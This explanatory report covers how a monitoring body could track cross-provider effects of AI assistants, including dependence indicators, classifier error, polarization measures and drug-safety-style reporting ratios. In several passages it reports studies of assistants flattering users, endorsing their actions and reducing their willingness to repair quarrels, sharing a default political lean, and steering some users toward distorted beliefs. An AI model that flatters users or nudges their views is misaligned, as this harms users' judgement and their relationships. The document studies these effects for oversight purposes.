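# Monitoring the societal effects of AI assistants across providers

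## What cross-provider effects are and why one company's data may miss them

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The term includes products that people use for companionship, such as Character.ai. A provider is a company that offers an assistant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that about half of American adults use these products, roughly a quarter use them daily, and one in ten use them for emotional support.

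Use on this scale has raised worries about society as well as individual users. For example, people may come to rely on assistants in ways that impair their lives, or groups of voters may drift further apart. A cross-provider effect is a change of this sort that arises from the combined use of several providers' assistants. It may not show clearly in any one company's records, but a monitoring body (an organisation or network of organisations that collects and analyses evidence across providers) might be able to detect it.

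The existence and size of many suspected effects are in dispute. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days. On average, participants ended up less lonely but socialised less with other people, and those who spent the most time with the model were lonelier. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how participants would have changed without one. In the Pew survey, people most often answered that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists education, labour and political radicalization among the areas where researchers struggle to study or forecast the effects of AI. A monitoring body would therefore need to be able to detect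 the absence of harm as well as its presence.

### Effects, incidents and faults

Exposure is how much and in what way a person or population uses AI assistants. To calculate a rate of harm, an analyst divides a count of harms by a denominator, which is the number of people or the amount of use. Suppose a helpline takes 300 calls in a year from people in distress over an assistant. If those calls come from a population of one million users, the rate is 30 per 100,000 users. If the population is 30 million, the rate is 1 per 100,000. If the rate doubles the next year, the increase is a signal, meaning a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove harm. A news story that prompted more people to call could also explain the increase.

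*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how to write a question that specifies its denominator. In its example, the denominator is the number of conversations per calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the numerator is the number of those in which the system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

A cross-provider effect differs from a single incident and from a fault in one model. An incident has a date and a victim, and an investigator with the transcript and the medical records can try to reconstruct it. If an update makes one assistant flatter its users more, the provider can compare answers from before and after the update, and reverse it. A cross-provider effect has no single transcript or update to examine. In practice, the three are sometimes hard to tell apart. An incident may be the first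 sign of a wider effect, and a fault in a model that many companies build into their products can look like a cross-provider effect until someone traces it to that model.

### Use that is split between assistants

A hypothetical user might spend three hours a day with AI assistants, split evenly among one at work, one on the phone, one for a hobby and one for company in the evening. If every provider reviews only accounts that pass two hours a day, none will review this person, because each sees only 45 minutes of use. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent predicted how emotionally people engaged with ChatGPT better than any other factor they examined. This is a correlation, and lonelier people may simply use chatbots more, but a monitor would want to know total use either way.

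Split use also inflates the total number of users, because adding up providers' counts includes the same person more than once. If a million people each use four assistants, the published counts add up to four million. A researcher who divides the number of people in treatment by that sum will report a quarter of the true rate.

People also move between platforms. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant had encountered harmful behaviour on several platforms, and another would look for a different platform if theirs changed in a way they disliked. When heavy users leave for another platform, the first company's data would show a fall in heavy use, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

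Many people who use AI assistants have used more than one. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports the share of adults who ever use each of seven chatbots. The shares add up to 116%, and only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses more than two. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. Zou adds that the companies' own records do not cover what people do on other platforms. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% of a tech-savvy sample used two or more models.

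The number of services people use is a poor guide to how much time they spend on each, though, and that time is unevenly split. IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* reports that ChatGPT accounted for 76% of the time British people spent on AI tools in January 2026. The measure leaves out AI inside other services, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, one company likely sees most of what a typical user does, and the even four-way split in the example is probably rare. The argument that split use hides effects from any one company is strongest for a minority of heavy users.

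### Small effects across very many users

An effect can be small overall because it is rare, even if it is severe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could lead a user into distorted beliefs about reality. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and rated the risk severe in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Phang and colleagues warn that a company may miss effects on such a small group when it averages or samples across its whole platform.

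Or the effect may be small but reach nearly everyone. Suppose, in another invented example, that assistants raise the number of users who seek treatment for some condition from 100 to 102 per 100,000 a year. A provider with five million users would expect 5,000 cases and get 5,100. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 71 (its standard deviation, the square root of 5,000), so the extra 100 cases are only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected count and could easily be due to chance. Ten such providers together would expect 50,000 cases and get 51,000. The standard deviation is now about 224, so the excess is 4.5 standard deviations, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

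This arithmetic supports pooling for small and medium-sized providers, but the case is much weaker for the largest. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by the time of the Claude study, so OpenAI does not need its rivals' data to reduce random error. It does lack a comparison with people who do not use assistants. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that platform data cover only active users and have no population denominator. They liken the problem to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette purchasers alone.

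A provider is best placed to see some slow changes. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a user who reads a conversation one exchange at a time is unlikely to notice a drift over months, while the developer can see it in aggregate data. The developer has this advantage only while the drift happens within its own product.

### Models that share a tendency

A provider can compare its assistant with an earlier version or with competitors, but neither comparison will reveal a tendency they all share. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in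 the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Any one of the models would have looked fairly ordinary beside the other ten, so detecting the tendency required a human baseline, which in this study was largely American.

Researchers disagree about how much models resemble each other more generally. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, followed by a long tail of other images with no second cluster. The researchers also objected that the original work treated a similarity score above 0.8 as convergence, when 20% to 32% of answers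 that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt already scored above that threshold. Some excess similarity remained after they corrected for this. They also criticized the original work for having no human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since partly addressed that criticism, finding that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of human writers in every language tested.

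Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared metaphors because they can be checked against a right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built them. Overlapping training data may explain much of this, and some of the answers may have been in that data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how much variety there is.

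Chatbots from different providers also tend to lean the same way in political answers, though less consistently. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on the 2026 Swedish election and found that their output tended towards the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats, unless the user told them otherwise. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which drew on 7,434 human raters, the default answers of every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, though the lean varied by issue. A shared lean in the answers does not show that voters' views have changed, but if they did change, no single provider would stand out as the source.

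### Harm that appears outside the chat

The Claude study shows how little researchers can learn from a transcript about what happens next. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could count actual harm only when the user mentioned it in the same chat, for instance by expressing regret about a message the assistant had drafted. Their count would miss someone who ended a marriage on an assistant's advice and never returned to the chat. They found signs of users adopting distorted beliefs or acting on them in 0.048% of conversations, and of users acting against their own values in 0.018%. They regard these figures as likely lower bounds.

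The person harmed is often someone other than the user. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants and found that flattering answers made people less willing to repair a quarrel, by 28% when the quarrel was hypothetical and by 10% when they discussed a real one of their own. The other party to the quarrel has no account with the provider and no way to give it feedback. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such effects, includes families in which shared access let parents inspect children's chat histories, which reduced the children's control over their own conversations. Parikh and colleagues also count people who never use an assistant as exposed, through their social networks and through institutions that use AI.

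Evidence of harm therefore tends to end up in places that have no records of how people use assistants. A clinic's staff know that a patient is ill but may never ask about chatbots. If the lean in the Swedish answers did sway any voters, the effect would appear in polls and election results, mixed with the effects of television debates and everything else in the campaign.

### Who holds which information

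In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) sort what a monitor needs into three kinds and identify who usually has each.

| Kind of information | Examples | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Number of users, volume of requests, use by industry and region | Model hosts, the companies that run a model on their servers |
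| Application use | Purpose of a request, such as therapy or screening CVs; chat logs that users agree to share | Application developers, the companies that build the product people see |
| Impacts and incidents | Reports of harm, surveys of affected people, employment rates | Mostly outside observers, though companies hold some of it, such as counts of closed accounts |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application. But when a learner practises French in Duolingo Max, Duolingo runs the application and OpenAI supplies the model. The host also processes the conversation, but Duolingo and its users may expect the host not to examine it. Models with openly available weights, which anyone can download, leave a larger gap in the data. When a person runs one on a home computer, no company records the conversation, and Stein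 and colleagues see no easy way to collect such data at scale.

None of the three kinds of data is much use alone. Without usage figures, researchers cannot tell how large a rise in clinic visits is relative to use. They also need data on outcomes to show harm, because usage figures don't measure it. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to lead in linking the three.

Three older systems already link scattered evidence in this way. In drug safety, regulators gather reports of suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale, check them against wider patient data, and can add a warning or withdraw the product. In disease surveillance, health agencies track illness across a whole population, including people who never took part in a study, to notice when a rate departs from its usual level. To monitor systemic financial risk, regulators look for weaknesses shared by many institutions,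 because banks that each look sound can still fail together.

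## Turning dependence and polarization into indicators

An indicator is a defined quantity that a monitor tracks over time to represent an effect such as dependence. A monitoring body can add up or compare providers' figures only if every provider counts the same thing, and so far they do not. About 6% of the 639,000 Claude conversations in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sought personal guidance. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice. ChatGPT's users may ask for more advice, but a looser definition at OpenAI could produce the same gap, since Anthropic left out requests for general information or opinions.

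### What counts as dependence

A person is dependent on an assistant if their reliance on it impairs their life or if they cannot readily reduce that reliance. A programmer who uses an assistant all day but could easily stop is not dependent, while someone who talks to one for forty minutes a night, loses sleep over it and has failed to stop probably is.

Affection for an assistant also differs from dependence. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, a 2026 paper, presents a questionnaire on emotional bonds with AI. People who scored higher on it also tended to say that AI helped them flourish (a correlation of 0.53). Each person answered only once, so the bond may not have caused the flourishing. Still, a monitor that counted every strong attachment as a harm would misclassify many contented users.

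### Questionnaires

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, describe six published scales.

| Scale | Items | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Symptoms adapted from psychiatric criteria for addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI Scale | 6 | Similar symptoms, adapted from a scale for social media addiction |
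| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Use for information and tasks, and interference with daily life |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, bad consequences, discomfort without access |
| LLMs Dependence Scale | 18 | Loss of independent problem-solving, discomfort without access |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Reliance for tasks and reliance for companionship, scored separately |

Tran and colleagues object that most of these scales give everyone a single severity score, so a person who uses an assistant to work faster may score the same as one who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12 avoids this. In their sample of 386 users in Spain, the answers fell into the same two groups, tasks and companionship, as in earlier English and Arabic samples. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. This is good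 evidence that the scale measures something stable in three languages. It does not show at what score harm begins, and the scale's developers do not assume that a high score means anything is wrong. The LLM-D12 therefore measures reliance, which is broader than dependence.

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes closer. Its items, reproduced in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), cover lost sleep, hiding one's use from family and failed attempts to cut down. But researchers keep altering it. The original has four answer options and adds up the scores, while the OpenAI and MIT trial used five and averaged them. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) dropped two items, including the one on failed attempts, because another scale in their survey already covered them. They also added an item, and they warn against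 comparing their scores with published cut-offs. Providers would have to agree on the wording, answer options and scoring before pooling results.

People's own descriptions may also disagree with the scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements on the dependence scales. They wrote about asking a chatbot first whatever the question, and about their skills fading. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss part of the experience, but some participants may have used "dependent" loosely, for a habit they could drop.

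### Time, failed attempts and displaced contact

Time spent and frequency of use are the easiest measures to collect because providers already log them. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. Phang and colleagues found that emotional dependence and problematic use rose over the trial among the participants who used ChatGPT most.

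The purpose of AI use may matter more for dependence than the amount. Suh and colleagues measured 114 adults' motives for using AI, then measured their problematic use a year later. Stronger motives of every kind predicted more problematic use, and emotional use accounted for more of that link than frequency of use did. This held even for people whose initial motives were practical. The sample was small, and 69 of the 114 had earlier taken part in an experiment that assigned them to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes. Even so, hours of use seem to be a better measure of exposure than of dependence.

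A question about failed attempts to cut down is closer to the definition and works whichever assistants a person uses, but it needs to ask separately whether people tried and whether they failed. Suppose 10% of users try to cut down in a year and three in ten of them fail, so 3% of all users report a failed attempt. The next year, a frightening news story prompts 20% to try, and again three in ten fail. The figure doubles to 6%, although people are no worse at stopping. Publishing both the share of users who tried and the share of those attempts that failed would show that only the first had changed.

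To measure displaced human contact, Williams and Scurrell (2026) suggest in *The Watchtower Imperative* tracking the ratio of a person's interactions with AI to those with people. This ratio can rise even when human contact hasn't fallen. For example, it doubles for someone who goes from one hour a day with an assistant to two and still spends four hours with friends and family. Asking directly how many hours someone spends with other people avoids this problem.

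### Classifying conversations

Providers can also have a language model read conversations and label signs of dependence. Sharma and colleagues graded reliance at four levels, from none to severe. A mild case might involve habitual checking, while in a severe case the user cannot function without the assistant. Across all their measures, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one, and the number of severe cases depends on that distinction.

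Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for 14 behaviours in 114 conversation histories that Character.AI and Replika users had donated. They found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of the histories, but harm linked to the AI in only 10.5%. The most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, and people can do either without being dependent.

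Language models met the researchers' accuracy standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They never detected the other two, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to other people, which are among the behaviours closest to dependence. These occurred once and five times in the data, respectively, so there was little to test on. Transcripts may also be a poor source for detecting compulsive return, since a person can open an app forty times a day without mentioning it, whereas the provider's logs would record each visit.

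### Published estimates and classifier error

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

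A weekly share of 0.15% could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show these signs every week, to nearly 8%, if different people do each week.

In Anthropic's data from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment and severe reliance each in more than one in 10,000 Claude conversations. Converting these shares of conversations into shares of users would require knowing how the conversations are spread among people. The 2026 figures of 6% and 15% concern requests for advice, so they do not update either estimate.

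All such estimates are sensitive to classifier error. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 users, 200 (0.2%) are dependent. A classifier flags 90% of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

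Only 180 of the 1,178 flagged users, about 15%, are dependent. The flagged share is 1.18%, nearly six times the true rate. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected estimate is (1.178% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, which is the true rate. But if the false alarm rate is really 1.1% and the analyst still assumes it is 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.31%, more than 50% too high. A provider that slightly changes its classifier could create or hide a trend this way.

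Test results can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested their classifiers on sets in which one example in five was positive, and caution that precision would differ at naturally occurring rates. On such a set, about 96% of the people flagged by the hypothetical classifier would be true positives.

OpenAI acknowledges accepting some false positives to catch more real cases, but its post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the 0.15% figure. If that is the raw share of users flagged, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make about two-thirds of the flags wrong.

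Heavy users also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of healthy users who send ten messages and 9.5% of those who send a hundred. Heavy use would then appear correlated with dependence even if the two were unrelated. Providers could control these errors by running their classifiers on a shared test set and having people check random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations.

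### Polarization

Issue polarization is growing distance between groups in their opinions. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 10, a simple measure is:

Issue gap = | average position of group A − average position of group B |

Affective polarization is growing hostility between groups. Surveys often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

Affective gap = average of (rating of own party − rating of the other party)

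If people rate their own party 75 and the other party 25, the gap is 50. It could rise to 60 because they like their own party more or because they dislike the other party more, and only the second change is growing hostility. A report should therefore give the two ratings separately. In a country with many parties, an analyst can average the ratings of the other parties, weighted by vote share.

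Assistants could widen or narrow political divisions. One that flatters its users may widen them by confirming what each side already thinks. But most chatbots lean the same way by default, so people who ask them about politics may drift towards the same answers. Suppose left-leaning voters average 3 on a question about taxes and right-leaning voters average 7. Everyone consults assistants that favour position 4 and moves a fifth of the way towards it. The averages become 3.2 and 6.4, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

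The average opinion in the country has moved from 5 to 4.8, towards the position that the assistants favour, but a monitoring body that looked only for rising polarization would report good news or nothing. Researchers sometimes divide the issue gap by the spread of opinion within each group. That ratio would stay the same, because the gap and the spread both shrink by a fifth. A monitoring body should publish the gap, the spread and the overall average, and let the public debate whether a narrower range of opinion is welcome.

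No provider can calculate these measures from conversations alone, because they also require the views of people who never discuss politics with an assistant. Providers can supply data on exposure, such as how many people ask political questions and how often.

### Baselines, age groups and languages

A baseline is the level or trend with which a monitor compares new figures. American surveys have asked people to rate the parties from cold to warm since the 1970s, and hostility was growing long before chatbots, so the baseline for affective polarization has to be the earlier trend. There is no comparable record for dependence on assistants, and the ways people use them are changing fast. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed donated conversations from 300 users, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that period, more participants treated ChatGPT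 as a companion, and ChatGPT's human-like language doubled. An indicator that counted such language would have risen because the product changed, whether or not users had become more dependent.

The mix of products also affects the overall rate. Phang and colleagues found that most of their emotion classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. The overall rate could jump if a provider promoted its voice mode, so text and voice need separate figures.

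Monitoring should also report figures separately by age group. Williams and Scurrell expect the risk that AI displaces human contact to be highest in adolescence and after 65. They see a separate risk for young people, who may lose practice at skills they are still learning. These are hypotheses about what to monitor, and the suggested measures still need testing.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that most of the evidence comes from rich countries. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations. If the hypothetical classifier had 99% specificity in English and 97% in Hindi, it would flag Hindi speakers at 2.7 times the rate of English speakers, even if dependence were equally common in both groups. Each language needs its own validation, and each country may too, since Tran and colleagues' Spanish sample included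 nobody living in Latin America.

### Indicators that providers optimise for

Once a provider trains its assistant to do well on an indicator, the indicator can improve without any change in users' lives. OpenAI reported that an update cut ChatGPT responses that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. This figure measures what ChatGPT wrote, not what users did afterwards. A user whom ChatGPT encourages to spend time with other people may see friends more often, or may start confiding in another app instead.

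Anthropic likewise measured flattery in Claude's advice on relationships, trained new models to reduce it, and found that the rate in Claude Opus 4.7 was about half that of the previous version. Reducing flattery is presumably good for users, but the company chose the definition and used its own models as graders in both training and measurement, so outsiders would want a separate check. User ratings can't provide that check, because Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

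A safer design includes at least one measure that providers cannot improve by changing what the assistant writes, and it lets people report benefits as well as harms.

### A specification for one indicator

The invented specification below uses a short survey because failed attempts to stop rarely show up in transcripts. OpenAI has already run surveys inside ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses to one of them, though the respondents were volunteers. Published usage data can help check the denominator. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on one such series, which covers only individual plans.

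| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| Name | Failed attempts to cut down, with impairment |
| Numerator | Adults who tried to reduce their use of AI assistants in the past three months, did not manage it, and say their use has made their sleep, work, studies or relationships worse |
| Denominator | All adults who used a participating assistant in the past 28 days |
| Wording | Identical questions and answer options for every provider, with effects on daily life rated from "much worse" to "much better" |
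| Collection | Every quarter, each provider invites the same fraction of its users at random; the monitoring body asks the same questions in an independent population survey |
| Weighting | Each answer counts as one divided by the number of participating assistants the person uses, to avoid double counting |
| Breakdowns | Age (18–25, 26–64, 65 and over), language, country, main purpose, text or voice |
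| Published alongside | Share who tried to cut down, share of those who failed, share who report improvements, response rate |
| Baseline | The first four quarters, kept separate for each breakdown |
| Changes to wording | Old and new versions run side by side for two quarters |
| Known weaknesses | Misses people who have never tried to stop; people in difficulty may not answer; under-18s need a separate version |

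## Collecting case reports, as drug-safety monitoring does

An indicator measures only an effect that someone has thought to define. Medicines regulators face the same problem, because a drug may have side effects that nobody looked for in its trials. They therefore also collect case reports, each describing a suspected harm to one person. A user, a relative, a clinician or a provider could submit such a report about an AI assistant.

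Gathering and analysing case reports is the core of pharmacovigilance, or drug-safety monitoring. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, trace the American system to the deaths of more than 100 people in the 1930s after they took an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to tell the regulator about suspected adverse reactions.

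### From a report to a warning

Suppose a woman's heart starts to race after she begins a new medicine. In Britain, she, her doctor or anyone else can report this to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the MHRA, the medicines and medical devices regulator. In the United States, the report would go to the Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Manufacturers must report to it, while doctors and patients may choose to. According to IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), the agency began absorbing FAERS into a larger platform in March 2026.

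A usable report identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. Staff code the description using a standard medical dictionary, so that "my heart was pounding" and "palpitations" count as the same reaction. They also look for duplicates, since the patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all have reported the same event.

National agencies then send their reports to VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a non-profit foundation in Sweden with about 200 staff, maintains the database and operates the WHO's drug-monitoring programme, which began in 1968 and supports more than 180 countries and regions. The database held over 40 million reports by the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a profile of it. Pooling reports matters most for rare reactions, because a small country may receive only one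 or two reports of each.

Analysts search the pooled reports for pairs of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. When they find such a signal, clinicians read the individual reports to check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether another illness could explain it, and whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug. If the drug still seems a plausible cause, the regulator may order a study, add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

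Pooled reports can also correct a first impression. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors who noticed early cases thought the raised risk might be general, but later analysis of reports to the US vaccine database showed that it was confined to younger men.

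### Vioxx and the limits of voluntary reports

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, went on sale in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before the manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes in patients taking the drug than in those taking a placebo. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the trial's results that the drug may have caused 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events worldwide.

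Case reports gave little warning of the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what analysts could have seen at each date. In VigiBase, the link crossed the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually received, about 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only after the risk had become public.

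Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller rofecoxib. Even a trial result could be misread. In 2000, a study found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on an older drug, naproxen, and the initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Publicity then changed who sent in reports. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, an analysis of American data, found that doctors' reports stayed level between that study and the addition of a warning to the label in 2002, while lawyers' reports grew substantially.

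Medical records would have shown the problem sooner, because doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug. Patadia and colleagues found that databases covering 30 million people in four European countries contained a strong signal by the third quarter of 2000. The four-year gap between the medical records and VigiBase may be somewhat exaggerated. The method used on the medical records did not correct for other differences between patients, and analysts at the time would have waited six months to a year for the data. The search of VigiBase was also narrow, since the three diagnostic terms that Patadia and colleagues list do not include plain "myocardial infarction".

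Moslemzadeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with British records. They could detect the risk within two years of the drug's launch when they compared patients with themselves at earlier dates, but needed three years when they compared patients with one another. The two methods gave different estimates of the risk's size, 83% and 18% respectively, but either would have revealed it before 2004.

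Voluntary reports work best for harms that are rare, striking and quick to appear. Poor sleep, loneliness and depression are common and have many causes, so a doctor may not suspect that a chatbot contributed to a patient's depression, just as a doctor may not suspect that an arthritis drug contributed to a patient's heart attack. A doctor is far more likely to report a case in which a patient has come to believe that a chatbot is a god.

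### Reporting ratios

Analysts usually do not know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare the mix of complaints about it with the mix for other drugs. Monitoring bodies could apply the same method to AI assistants. In an invented example, a monitoring body has received 2,200 reports and wants to know whether assistants that retain details from earlier conversations attract more complaints of dependence than those that do not.

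| | Dependence | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants with memory | 60 (a) | 340 (b) | 400 |
| Other assistants | 90 (c) | 1,710 (d) | 1,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of reports that mention dependence in the first group by the share in the second:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 15% ÷ 5% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 60 to 340 in the first group and 90 to 1,710 in the second:

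ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (60 × 1,710) ÷ (340 × 90) ≈ 3.35

With few reports, a high ratio could be due to chance, so analysts also calculate a range of plausible values. The formula in *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* (2026), a study of two cancer drugs, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 4.7 for this ROR. The whole interval is above 1, which is the value for no difference.

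*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* describes a common test for a signal, which requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, a confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from what chance would produce) of at least 4. The invented data pass this test, with a chi-squared of about 51.

This result would justify an investigation, but it would not show that memory makes people dependent, because people who already talk to an assistant every night may choose one that remembers them. The ratio also doesn't measure risk. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, which applies the method to brain-cancer drugs, treats such ratios only as a source of hypotheses.

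Dividing by the number of users can reverse the comparison. Suppose 40 million people use the assistants with memory and 10 million use the others. The first group then produces 1.5 reports of dependence per million users and the second produces 9. Assistants with memory still have a PRR of 3 because their users report other problems much less often.

### When every assistant has the same effect

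A more serious weakness of reporting ratios is that they can miss effects shared by all providers' assistants. Suppose all assistants make people dependent to the same degree, and 15% of reports mention dependence, both for assistants with memory (60 of 400) and for the rest (270 of 1,800). The PRR is 15% ÷ 15% = 1, so there is no signal, although the harm is more widespread than in the first example.

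Drug monitoring partly avoids this problem because it normally compares each drug with all other drugs combined, as *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* explains, and most drugs do not cause the reaction in question. Heart attacks and strokes dominated the reports about both Vioxx and its close relative celecoxib, so each stood out against medicines in general. An analyst who compared the two painkillers only with each other could have missed the problem they shared.

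The comparison group therefore has to be products other than AI assistants. A monitoring body could take reports about other digital products on the same form and code them in the same way. If 330 of the 2,200 reports about assistants mention dependence (15%), against 150 of 3,000 about the other products (5%), the PRR is 3 and the effect shared by assistants becomes visible.

The result would depend largely on which products are chosen for comparison. Social media and video games may also be hard to give up, and if 15% of reports about them mention dependence, the ratio returns to 1. That would mean only that dependence comes up as often in reports about assistants as in reports about those products, which many people would not find reassuring. Comparison with banking or map apps would make assistants look worse, partly because people rarely confide in those apps. The monitoring body should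 name several comparison groups in advance and publish a ratio for each. It would also have to collect the reports itself, because the best-known databases of AI incidents leave out products that do not use AI.

### Existing databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public website that accepts submissions about harm from any AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news about AI incidents. Dai and colleagues note that entries in such collections typically describe news events rather than individual experiences. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database is about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software.

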